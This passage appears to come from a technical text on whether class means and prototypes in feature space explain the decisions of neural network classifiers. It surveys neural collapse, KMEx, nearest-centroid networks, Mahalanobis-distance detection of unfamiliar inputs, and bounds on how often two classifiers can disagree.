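Ordinary training often does not reach neural collapse, even on the training data. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They measured how evenly the class means spread out using effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the means occupy. The symmetric arrangement of neural collapse would give an effective rank of 9 on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. The measured values were 8.6 and 57.1, so the class means were close to symmetric with 10 classes but far from it with 100. On CIFAR-100, the average squared distance between an embedding and its class's weight vector was 0.83, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.59 for vectors of length 1.

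Koromilas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lengths of the vectors. If a network doubles every embedding and halves every weight vector, the logits stay the same, but the usual training penalty on large weights falls. Once the training images are on the correct side of every boundary, larger logits also reduce the loss. The loss can therefore keep falling while the angles between the vectors stay the same.

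Koromilas and colleagues propose rescaling all embeddings and weight vectors to length 1 and dropping the biases, as Qi and colleagues did when they turned single photographs into weight vectors. A network with this constraint picks the class with the nearest weight vector, so it also picks the class with the nearest mean if the weight vectors and class means coincide. To bring them together, Koromilas and colleagues propose two losses that compare each weight vector with all the embeddings in the current training batch, whereas cross-entropy compares each embedding with all the weight vectors. Both losses raised the effective rank on CIFAR-100 to 99.0 and lowered the average squared distance to 0.01.

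The new losses raised ImageNet accuracy to 76.7% and 76.5%, from 75.4% with ordinary cross-entropy. Most of the improvement, however, came from constraining the length of the vectors. An older method that rescales the vectors but otherwise keeps cross-entropy reached 76.4%, with an effective rank of 96.2 and the same distance of 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

Supervised contrastive learning trains an encoder without a classification head, by pulling embeddings of the same class together and pushing those of different classes apart. Researchers usually train a linear head on the encoder afterwards, but Koromilas and colleagues instead used the class means as weight vectors. This matched the accuracy of a trained head on three datasets, including ImageNet (75.1%), and exceeded it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (86.8% against 84.8%). A classifier built this way compares inputs with class means by design.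 However, the experiment compared only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the trained head made the same decisions. The two classifiers also used different embeddings, because the class means came from extra layers that the usual procedure discards.

### Unbalanced classes and large vocabularies

The theory of neural collapse assumes that all classes have equally many training examples. When they don't, a head can learn to favour the common classes through longer weight vectors or larger biases, whereas a class mean contains no information about how common its class is. We should therefore expect the head to assign some embeddings to a common class even though they lie slightly closer to the mean of a rare one.

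The weight vectors of rare classes can also merge if the class imbalance is severe enough. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) cites theoretical work on this effect, called "minority collapse", in a setting where half of the classes have many more examples than the other half. A head with merged weight vectors gives the merged classes the same score unless their biases differ, so no set of distinct class means can reproduce it.

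Losses that favour collapse seem to improve accuracy when classes are imbalanced. Koromilas and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Ordinary cross-entropy then reached 70.2% accuracy, while their two losses reached 77.3% and 76.3%. Fixing the weight vectors in the symmetric arrangement before training was less reliable. It raised accuracy to 71.3% on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 37.4% to 36.2% on a similarly imbalanced CIFAR-100. These accuracies don't measure how well the head weights and class means agree under imbalance.

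Language models, whose classes are the possible next words and word fragments, depart even further from the theory. Wu and Papyan trained such models on short children's stories, with 29,233 classes and embeddings of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. At most d + 1 class means can form the symmetric arrangement in d dimensions, so full collapse was impossible. The classes were also very unequal in size, and training lasted at most ten epochs. The models also could not reach zero error, because the same text can have different continuations. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about a quarter of those continue without a comma.

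As the language models grew larger and trained for longer, the embeddings of each class became less scattered relative to the distances between class means. The alignment between weight vectors and centred class means did not consistently improve with size. Agreement between the head and the nearest-class-mean rule on held-out text increased with size and training. It was far above chance, but chance is easy to exceed here because a uniform random guess among 29,233 classes would match the head only about once in 29,000 tries. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, those with higher agreement tended to predict held-out text better.

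Agreement can rise without alignment because it does not require alignment as Wu and Papyan measure it. They centre the class means but not the weight vectors. Any component that all the weight vectors share therefore lowers the cosines, although it adds the same amount to every logit and changes no decision. Mismatches between weight vectors and class means also have little effect on decisions when they lie in directions along which embeddings hardly vary.

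### Weight vectors as prototypes

The same problem affects the most direct comparison of weight vectors with data. Boubekki and Clemmensen begin with a theorem that every convolutional classifier is already a prototype model, with its weight vectors as the prototypes. In such a network, z is the average of the vectors h_r for the R regions of the image. Because averaging and taking a dot product with a fixed vector can happen in either order,

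w_k·z = (1/R) Σ_r w_k·h_r.

The network therefore behaves as if it compared every region with every weight vector and averaged the results. The theorem leaves out the biases, which would add a constant to each logit. It is correct, but it holds for any weight vectors, including random ones. It makes the weight vectors prototypes by definition and does not involve distance.

Boubekki and Clemmensen themselves find the weight vectors unsatisfactory as prototypes. Cross-entropy trains a weight vector to put its class on the right side of the boundaries, but doesn't require the vector to lie near the class or point along it. To check this, they trained a ResNet34 on three datasets and computed the average cosine between each weight vector and the embeddings of its own class. On CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, the average was 0.51. They then applied k-means, a clustering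 method that minimizes the total squared distance from the embeddings to their nearest centres. With one centre per class, the centre is the class mean, and its average cosine with the embeddings of its own class was 0.93. In a two-dimensional map of the dataset's 20 sparrow species, the weight vectors were scattered and rarely near their species, while the k-means centres lay inside the clusters.

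The gap between 0.51 and 0.93 overstates how far the weights depart from the third property of neural collapse, which predicts that weight vectors align with the *centred* class means. The cosines appear to measure angles from the origin instead. Embeddings of different classes often share a large common component, so even a class mean has a considerable cosine with the embeddings of other classes (0.47 on CUB-200). A weight vector perfectly aligned with m_k − g would lack this component, so its cosine with its own class would be below 0.93.

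We can estimate how much lower. Let r be the average cosine between a class mean and its own class, and q its average cosine with other classes. If all c class means have the same length and the same angle between each pair, the cosine between two of them is about q/r. A perfectly aligned weight vector then has an average cosine with its own class of about

r·√((1 − 1/c)(1 − q/r)).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the cosines that Boubekki and Clemmensen report.

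| Dataset | Class mean and own class (r) | Class mean and other classes (q) | Weight vector and own class | Estimate for a perfectly aligned weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| STL10 (10 kinds of objects and animals) | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

By this estimate, centring accounts for about half of the gap on MNIST, two thirds on CUB-200 and most on STL10. The rest of the gap suggests a real but moderate misalignment. The estimate is rough because real class means are not perfectly symmetric, and cosines with centred vectors would be a better test. A high cosine with the data isn't evidence of a good prototype, because on CUB-200 the part prototypes of ProtoPNet had an average cosine of 0.98 with their own class and 0.97 with all other classes.

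When Boubekki and Clemmensen replaced the head with KMEx, which assigns each test image to the class of the nearest k-means centre, accuracy stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and fell from 86.1% to 85.6% on STL10 and from 79.1% to 78.6% on CUB-200. This is limited support for class means, because the test used five centres per class and doesn't show how the single centre behind the cosine of 0.93 would have performed. A class with several centres can also have bent boundaries, which no linear head can reproduce. Given only their accuracies, the two CUB-200 classifiers could agree on anywhere from 57.7% to 99.5% of the images.

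Weight vectors can be informative about classes without lying among the data. Méndez and colleagues, in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, took five image networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes, and kept the 1,000 weight vectors that correspond to the standard ImageNet classes. They replaced the logits with the cosines between the embedding and the weight vectors. Accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, from 83.3% to 82.7% in one network. For these heads, picking the nearest weight vector after rescaling the embedding and the weight vectors to length 1 is almost as accurate as the original rule.

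But these prototypes are not class means. Méndez and colleagues trained a small network to tell weight vectors from image embeddings, and it succeeded 99.75% of the time, so the two occupy different regions of the embedding space. They also found that the relationships between classes differ. The neighbours of each class matched the neighbours of its name in a text encoder's embedding space better when weight vectors represented the classes than when averages of up to 50 images did. When weight vectors were used to connect the image encoder to the text encoder, the top-ranked caption for a photograph was correct 32% of the time, against 21% with averaged images.

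### Scoring by class means in 36 networks

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky ran the broadest test of class means in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They took 36 trained networks (15 for images, 3 for audio and 18 for language), left the encoders unchanged, and classified inputs with class means. They scored each class by the dot product of the embedding with the class mean rescaled to length 1. This is a nearest-prototype rule for the rescaled means, because among prototypes of equal length, the one with the largest dot product is also the nearest. It can differ from the nearest-class-mean rule when the original means have unequal lengths, because it ranks classes by cosine similarity to their means rather than by distance.

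Avidan and colleagues tested how closely this rule matches a trained head by training a new linear classifier on 90% of the embeddings and comparing it with the rule on the remaining 10%. They also correlated the two classifiers' per-class accuracies to see whether the same classes were hard for both.

| Networks | Average accuracy lead of the trained linear classifier | Average correlation of accuracy across classes |
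|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.7 points | 0.87 |
| Next-word prediction | 6.3 points | 0.76 |
| Audio | 8.8 points | 0.82 |
| Masked-word prediction | 12.1 points | 0.58 |

Among the image networks, the gap between the trained classifier and class means varied with how the network was trained. In the three networks trained on class labels, the trained classifier was at most 1.6 points ahead and was slightly behind in two cases. In the other 12, which were trained without class labels or from captions, it led by 2.8 to 10 points. We would expect this if training with a linear head brings the class means and the best linear classifier closer together. One of the three label-trained networks is a ViT-B/16, whose 768-dimensional embedding is generally too small for exact prototypes of 1,000 classes. Class means can therefore match a linear classifier's accuracy even when the classifier can't be converted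 exactly into prototypes.

The comparison is still indirect because it used new linear classifiers rather than the heads the networks had trained with. A high correlation across classes also doesn't mean that the two rules agree on individual inputs. For next-word prediction, Avidan and colleagues mostly used embeddings from one to four layers before the last, because class means work best there, while the model's own head takes its input from a later layer.

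A rotation experiment by Avidan and colleagues explains why class means fail when they do. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, a large image network trained without labels, scoring by class means gave an average accuracy of 85.5% on ImageNet. Each embedding is the sum of its class mean and a deviation from that mean. Avidan and colleagues applied a different random rotation to each class's deviations, then added them back to the class mean. This left the class means, the lengths of the deviations and the relations between examples of the same class unchanged. Accuracy rose to 100%, so the original errors came from the directions of the deviations relative to the class means.

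Rotation raised accuracy because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given class mean, so a rotated deviation barely changes the score of any class. In the original embeddings, deviations tend to point towards or away from particular class means, so they can lift a competing class's score above that of the correct one. Rotation also raised accuracy to at least 99.9% in the other networks for which Avidan and colleagues report the experiment.

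The rotation doesn't change the distance from any embedding to its own class mean, yet the classifier's error rate falls from one in seven images to zero. We therefore can't use that distance alone to determine whether an image is at risk of misclassification. Comparisons between classes support the same conclusion. Classes with more scattered embeddings tended to have lower accuracy, but among 89 classes with almost the same relative spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

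The decision depends mainly on an embedding's position relative to a few competing classes. For each ImageNet class, Avidan and colleagues recorded which wrong class scored highest on each of its roughly 1,300 images. A single rival scored highest on more than half of the images, and 14 rivals on average covered 90% of them. When the classifier had to choose only between the correct class and its six main rivals, its accuracy was within three points of its accuracy with all 1,000 classes. The rivals are often similar things, such as jaguar and cheetah for leopard, or things that appear together, such as plate for king crab. An explanation based on class means can therefore focus on a few differences in distance. Avidan and colleagues identified the main rivals by measuring how much a class's embeddings vary in the direction of every other class's mean. This worked better than choosing the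 classes with the closest means, so distances between prototypes are an imperfect guide to which classes the network confuses.

### When class means can replace the head

For class means, premise 2 holds exactly in two cases. The first is the limit of complete neural collapse, which requires balanced classes and, for K classes, an embedding with at least K − 1 dimensions. The second is a classifier whose weight vectors and biases are set from the class means.

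Head weights and class means approximately coincide in many image classifiers trained on balanced labels until almost no training errors remain. The approximation is least reliable for close decisions. The head's logit gaps will not perfectly match the suitably scaled distance differences, but the mismatch changes the predicted class only if it is larger than the head's margin. The head and the nearest-class-mean rule will usually both classify a clear gull as a gull. If the head scores gull only slightly above tern, the nearest class mean may be the tern's, and people often want explanations for such borderline photographs.

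The premise that head weights and class means coincide has little support for language models, for classes of very unequal size and for encoders not trained on the classes being predicted. The nearest-class-mean rule may still be accurate in these cases, but it is a different classifier from the head, and distances to class means explain only the decisions of the nearest-class-mean rule. Accuracy doesn't measure how often the two rules differ, so anyone who offers class means as an explanation should report how often the rules agree on new inputs. This requires only one pass through the training data to compute the means and one through a test set to compare the decisions.

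## What distance records that the linear head ignores

Even if a linear head and the nearest-class-mean rule agree on every input, the distances contain information that the decision does not use. The distance from a photograph's embedding to the gull mean indicates how typical the pictured bird is of gulls, roughly as a pigeon is a more typical bird than a penguin. A linear head only compares classes with each other, so it can be confident about a photograph that resembles none of the birds in its training set.

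### Confidence far from every prototype

In the cone-shaped class regions of a head without biases, an embedding z can move away from every prototype while the predicted probability of its class rises. Hess and colleagues propose the *Gauss-confidence*, a score that depends on distance. For a class with prototype p_k, it is exp(−‖z − p_k‖²), which equals 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 as z moves away in any direction. The table compares it with the head's probability in the earlier example with prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

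| Embedding | Squared distances | Head's probability of class 1 | Gauss-confidence of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 and 2 | 88% | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 5 and 9 | 98.2% | 0.007 |
| (30, 10) | 941 and 981 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Dividing each class's Gauss-confidence by the sum over all classes gives a softmax over the negative squared distances, which here equals the head's own probabilities. The division cancels whatever the classes' scores have in common, including the effect of a large distance to all of them.

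*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for whole networks. If we multiply almost any input by a large enough number, a ReLU network gives some class a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The network divides input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each, so a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, where the logit gaps keep growing.

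The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. But networks can still be overconfident about valid images. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on noise.

A *radial basis function* (RBF) head avoids this by computing its scores from terms that, like the Gauss-confidence, shrink with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that if an RBF network works directly on the inputs, all its logits approach zero far from the training data, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* that many part-prototype networks also have RBF heads.

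When an RBF head follows an encoder, its scores drop for unusual inputs only if the encoder places those inputs far from the prototypes. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes such a classifier. It applies a separate learned linear transformation to the embedding for each class, measures the distance from each result to that class's centroid, and picks the class with the smallest distance. That distance is also its measure of uncertainty. The scores need not sum to 1, so they can all be low.

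Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether this uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906 and the RBF classifier 0.861, although the two were equally accurate on CIFAR-10. The likely reason is *feature collapse*, in which the encoder maps quite different inputs to nearly the same embedding. A training penalty that keeps the scores sensitive to changes in the input raised the RBF classifier's AUROC to 0.927 but lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

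This training method was hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until a different constraint replaced the penalty. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), describes such methods as attractive when speed is critical, but cites a warning that their reliability depends on architecture and training choices.

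### Gauss-confidence and one-pixel attacks

Hess and colleagues used the Gauss-confidence with class means as prototypes, and trained the encoder further to move embeddings closer to their class mean. They then tried one-pixel attacks, which change a single pixel to make the network misclassify an image. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the share of successful attacks fell from 44–52% to 13–18% for one architecture and from 33–34% to 5–7% for another. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

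We can't attribute this improvement to the new score alone, because the encoder changed too. Hess and colleagues also treat any prediction with a Gauss-confidence below 0.1 as an outlier. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability cannot fall below 0.1, so the same threshold would have no effect on an ordinary network. They did check that a somewhat higher threshold would not have helped the ordinary networks, whose confidence in the wrong class was mostly above 0.5.

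Distance did not detect all the attacks either. The attacks that still succeeded had an average Gauss-confidence of 0.49 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for predictions on unaltered images, so many of the altered images must have had embeddings fairly close to the mean of the wrong class.

Gauss-confidence was more informative about images that were unusual to begin with. The handwritten digits with the highest Gauss-confidence were clearly written, and those with the lowest were hard to read. Ordinary networks generally classified a noise image as some digit with more than 90% confidence, but the image's Gauss-confidence was close to zero.

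### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but the embeddings of a class usually vary more in some directions than in others. *Mahalanobis distance* measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose the gull mean is (4, 1), gull embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated. The embeddings (6, 1) and (4, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are (2/2)² = 1 and (2/0.5)² = 16, so the second is much less typical of gulls.

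In general, the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the class mean m_k is

D_k(z) = (z − m_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m_k),

where the covariance matrix Σ describes how embeddings vary around their class means, pooled over all classes. As Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) explain in *ReMaD*, this is ordinary squared Euclidean distance after a transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction the same spread.

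Mahalanobis distance also does not depend on the encoder's coordinates. If we multiply the first entry of every embedding by 10, the spread in that entry grows by the same factor, so D_k stays the same. This holds for any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings. Two networks with identical logits and no redundant dimensions therefore have the same Mahalanobis distances, even if their Euclidean distances differ.

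Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, derive the distance from a statistical model in which each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around its mean, and all the clouds share the covariance matrix Σ. If class k has frequency π_k, its score for an embedding z is log π_k − ½D_k(z), up to a constant. Multiplying out D_k gives a term zᵀΣ⁻¹z that is the same for every class, and dropping it leaves

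m_kᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½m_kᵀΣ⁻¹m_k + log π_k.

This is the logit of a linear head with weight vector Σ⁻¹m_k and the remaining terms as its bias. Picking the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is therefore also a linear rule. The term that drops out, like ‖z‖² in the Euclidean case, grows without limit as an embedding moves away from all the data.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of softmax networks might therefore be Gaussian, but this doesn't follow from the equivalence. A softmax head gives the probability of each class for a given embedding, so the embeddings could have any distribution. We need the training data to find out which embeddings are common.

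### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To detect unfamiliar inputs, Lee and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance from each input to the nearest class mean and reject the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, with a lower share being better.

The table gives this share for networks trained on ImageNet, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. The first column comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) and the second from *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026). The columns differ partly because they cover different networks.

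| Score | 44 networks (2025) | 3 networks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance after rescaling embeddings to length 1 | 34.9% | 47.4% |
| The same, combined with the variance of the distances across classes | – | 44.7% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance is unreliable across networks. In Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%. They trace the problem to the lengths of the embeddings, which in many networks vary far more than the Gaussian model predicts. Short embeddings get small distances whether or not the image is familiar, so even images of a single colour can be accepted. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 narrowed the range to between 17.7% and 52.5%. However, the distances then depend again on the encoder's coordinates,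 because length does.

Kim and Yoon improve on this by using the distances to all the classes. A familiar image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one tends to have no clear nearest class. Performance still depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the method is tested on. In iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, 16% of images were misclassified as familiar, compared with 76% in a set chosen to be similar to ImageNet.

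The most useful distances may come from layers before the embedding that is passed to the head. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers. Mahalanobis distance in the last layer rejected 55% of them, and combining it with distances in earlier layers raised this to 91%. *TrustMix* (2026) also reports a better signal from intermediate layers in deeper networks.

A small distance does not show that an input is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs and gave them overlapping embeddings. A better distance cannot fully solve this problem. For several ImageNet networks,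 even a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not completely separate the harder sets.

### Cause and reliability

Suppose a network with a linear head labels a photograph as a gull, and an explanation adds, "This photograph is far from all the birds the model was trained on." The statement may be true and useful, but the distance did not influence the choice. Once we know the logits, the distance does not help us predict the label. Whatever makes the photograph unusual may still have affected the label. A blue tint, for instance, might move the embedding away from every class mean and also raise the gull logit. The tint's effect on the logits would then explain the choice, but the distance does not reveal that effect.

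An explanation may report how reliable an answer is as well as what caused it. People often ask for an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer, and a doctor explaining a diagnosis might reasonably add that the case is unlike any they have treated. Typicality is therefore worth reporting, but not as the cause of the network's answer. The two claims also need different tests, because a claim about cause must match what the network computes, while a claim about reliability must predict when its answers are wrong.

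Distance only partly passes the second test. It can identify many photographs of things outside the network's classes, for which every available label is wrong. It is less informative about errors on familiar classes, where the direction in which an embedding deviates from its class mean can matter more than how far it deviates. An input can also be unusual in ways irrelevant to the task. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare a highly abnormal medical measurement, which we would want to detect, with an abnormal surface temperature on a distant planet, which has no bearing on a diagnosis.

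Distance can be a cause of a system's decision if the system uses it to decide. Bolluyt and Comaniciu use one Mahalanobis distance both to classify an image and to reject it if the nearest class is too far away. They leave out directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary, because dividing by a tiny spread magnifies noise. Their method detected unfamiliar images better than Euclidean and plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. In such a system, "too far from every class" is the actual reason for a rejection, although the choice between classes still depends only on differences between distances.

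What to tell a user therefore depends on the system as well as the photograph:

| Case | What to tell the user |
|---|---|
| Linear head, photograph close to the gull mean | Gull scored higher than the other classes, and by how much. The distance check found nothing unusual, but it can miss unfamiliar species. |
| Linear head, photograph far from every class mean | Gull scored higher than the other classes, and by how much. The photograph is also unlike the training data. The network did not take this into account, so the label needs checking. |
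| RBF head, all scores low | Gull was the closest class but a poor match. The low score reflects the distance. |
| System with a distance threshold, photograph beyond it | The system gave no label because the photograph was too far from every class. |

A raw distance of 941 means little to a user, so it is better to report the share of familiar photographs that are at least as far away. Those photographs should come from outside the training set, because training embeddings cluster more tightly and would make ordinary new photographs look unusual.

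The warning should also reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows something outside the network's classes, and the detector performs like the best one in the table, flagging 5% of familiar photographs and about 55% of unfamiliar ones. Only about one in ten flagged photographs would then be unfamiliar, but a flag would still be a good reason to check the label.

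## Replacing the linear head with a nearest-prototype rule

If we remove a network's linear head and give each input the class of its nearest prototype, distance in feature space determines the class. Distances then explain exactly how the new classifier gets from an embedding to a class. They explain the original network only to the extent that its head agrees with the new rule.

### Converting a trained network with KMEx

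Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, introduced KMEx, the rule that Boubekki and Clemmensen later used in place of ResNet34's head. The conversion has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
2. Compute the embeddings of the training images and run k-means separately on each class. Most of the experiments used five centres per class.
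3. Give a new image the class of the centre nearest to its embedding.
4. Show the user the training images nearest to that centre.

Several centres can represent a varied class better than one mean. Gulls in flight and gulls on water, for example, might each get a centre. The conversion is also quick. Training a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and converting it took about 10 minutes, while training ProtoPNet, a network with built-in prototypes, took 107 minutes on the same hardware.

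All 15 distances affected every logit in Li and colleagues' digit network, but KMEx assigns the class of the nearest centre, so one comparison image can summarize its decision. The image doesn't show how close the nearest centre of another class was, which we need to know to tell a clear decision from a narrow one. It also only stands in for the centre, which is an average of many embeddings. Gautam and colleagues justify this substitution by noting that k-means is unlikely to put a centre far from the data.

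KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original ResNet34's on all seven datasets tested, but this depended on how the centres were chosen. With bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits clusters in two, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.4% to 75.1% on MNIST.

To test the explanations, Gautam and colleagues also produced heatmaps for KMEx and the original network with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each pixel a share of it. On every dataset, the heatmaps of the three other prototype networks differed from the original's at least 3.7 times as much as KMEx's did. Gautam and colleagues expected this, because KMEx shares its encoder with the original network and most of the computation happens there. We therefore learn little from this result about the effect of replacing the head.

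Another test counted "ghosted" prototypes, those that are not the nearest prototype to any training example. KMEx had none, while in ProtoPNet their share ranged from 16% to 70% across datasets. A user looking through ProtoPNet's prototypes would see many that match no group of training images. A ghosted prototype can still affect a logit, however, because ProtoPNet multiplies its similarity scores by learned weights and adds them up.

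KMEx also did best on a measure of how distinct the prototypes are from one another. That measure applies softmax to the distances between prototypes, so multiplying every embedding by 10 would improve the score without changing the prototypes' relative positions. A more concrete test used portraits labelled for 40 attributes. As the number of prototypes grew, the training images nearest to KMEx's centres covered more of the attributes, whereas ProtoPNet's coverage stopped at 32.

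### Accuracy and agreement

Gautam and colleagues call a converted model faithful if its accuracy and explanations match those of the original network. But they also state that the conversion produces "another model", whose predictions come from prototypes that the original did not contain. KMEx's distances are faithful to this new model, because it uses them to make its predictions. Equal accuracy does not show that the distances are also faithful to the original network, and that must be tested empirically.

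Suppose two classifiers are each right on 79 of 100 photographs. The first could be wrong on photographs 1 to 21 and the second on photographs 22 to 42. They would then disagree on 42 photographs, despite having the same accuracy. They can't disagree on more, because they must both be right on at least 58. In general, if the accuracies are a and b, the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree lies between

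|a − b| and (1 − a) + (1 − b),

or between |a − b| and 1 if the second expression exceeds 1.

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen fitted different heads to the same frozen CIFAR-10 encoder. The linear head classified 78.97% of images correctly, and the head with one prototype per class 79.18%. With these accuracies, the two heads could disagree on anywhere from 0.2% to 41.9% of images.

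The table applies the bounds to KMEx. The result for CUB-200, the bird dataset, comes from an additional experiment with ten centres per class.

| Dataset | Original head | KMEx | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0–1.2% |
| CelebA (two classes) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 0.2–3.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 0.2–15.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% | 0.1–15.3% |
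| STL-10 | 91.8% | 91.9% | 0.1–16.3% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 0.1–26.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 0.3–29.1% |
| CUB-200 | 78.6% | 78.4% | 0.2–43.0% |

The two classifiers' accuracies guarantee that they agree on at least 98.8% of test images on MNIST, but only 57% on CUB-200. The true disagreement is probably far below the maximum these figures allow, because both classifiers use the same embeddings and will tend to fail on the same difficult images. If two classifiers with 79% accuracy made their errors independently, they would disagree on 33% to 38% of images. Shared embeddings should reduce this further, though we can't tell from accuracy alone by how much.

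With bisecting k-means, the nearest-centre rule was 34.5 percentage points less accurate than the original CIFAR-10 head. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 34.5% of the images, so distances to those centres would be a poor explanation of the head.

Researchers often directly measure how well a surrogate, a simple model built to explain an existing one, agrees with the original. They call this agreement fidelity. *Alike Parts* (2026) measures the fidelity of nearest-prototype surrogates for tabular data on examples not used to select the prototypes. Considering which features matter to the original model when choosing prototypes tended to raise fidelity, but the evidence was weak (p ≈ 0.068).

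Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines it relative to a stated distribution of inputs. For a two-class problem, its measure is the average squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the original's. This is stricter than checking whether the two models choose the same class. If the original gives "gull" a probability of 99% and the surrogate gives it 51%, both choose gull, but the squared difference is 0.23.

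*AtomEx* (2026) shows how much measured agreement between a classifier and its substitute can depend on the choice of inputs. It approximates a vision transformer with a separate scorecard for each class. The scorecards don't use distances to class prototypes, but they raise the same question of how well a substitute matches the original. Overall agreement was about 99%, but most of the images had little to do with the class in question. Agreement was 99–100% on images that the transformer rejected by a wide margin and between 51% and 80% on those it rejected narrowly, although there were only 18 of the latter.

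*AtomEx* also includes a harder test with images from the five classes whose weight vectors are closest in angle to the target class's. The scorecards accepted many of these images although the original network rejected them. We should expect a similar pattern when a nearest-prototype rule replaces a linear head, so a single agreement figure for all birds could hide frequent disagreement over whether an image shows a gull or a tern.

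### Training the encoder together with its prototypes

KMEx uses an encoder already trained with a linear head. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, instead train the encoder for the nearest-prototype rule from the start. Their network, DNC, has no linear head and, on ImageNet, represents each class by up to four centres. It compares the embedding with these centres by cosine similarity, which is equivalent to distance when all the vectors have length 1.

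Training alternates between grouping each class's embeddings around its centres and adjusting the encoder to make each embedding more similar to the nearest centre of its own class than to the nearest centre of any other class. Each adjustment changes the embeddings, so the centres must be updated too. Recomputing them from the whole training set each time would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues update each centre as a running average, using recent batches of images, which slows training by only about 5%.

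DNC was slightly more accurate than networks with the same encoder design and a linear head, by 0.23 to 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 to 0.32 points on ImageNet, where the best DNC network reached 83.68%. With ResNet101 on ImageNet, four centres per class gave 77.80% accuracy, compared with 77.52% for a linear head. A single mean per class was slightly worse than the linear head, at 77.31%, even though the encoder had been trained with it.

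In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced every centre with the embedding of its closest training image for the last 10 of 100 training epochs. This replacement removes the mismatch in KMEx between the centre used for classification and the photograph shown to the user. ImageNet accuracy for ResNet50 fell only from 76.49% to 76.37%, compared with 76.20% for the linear head.

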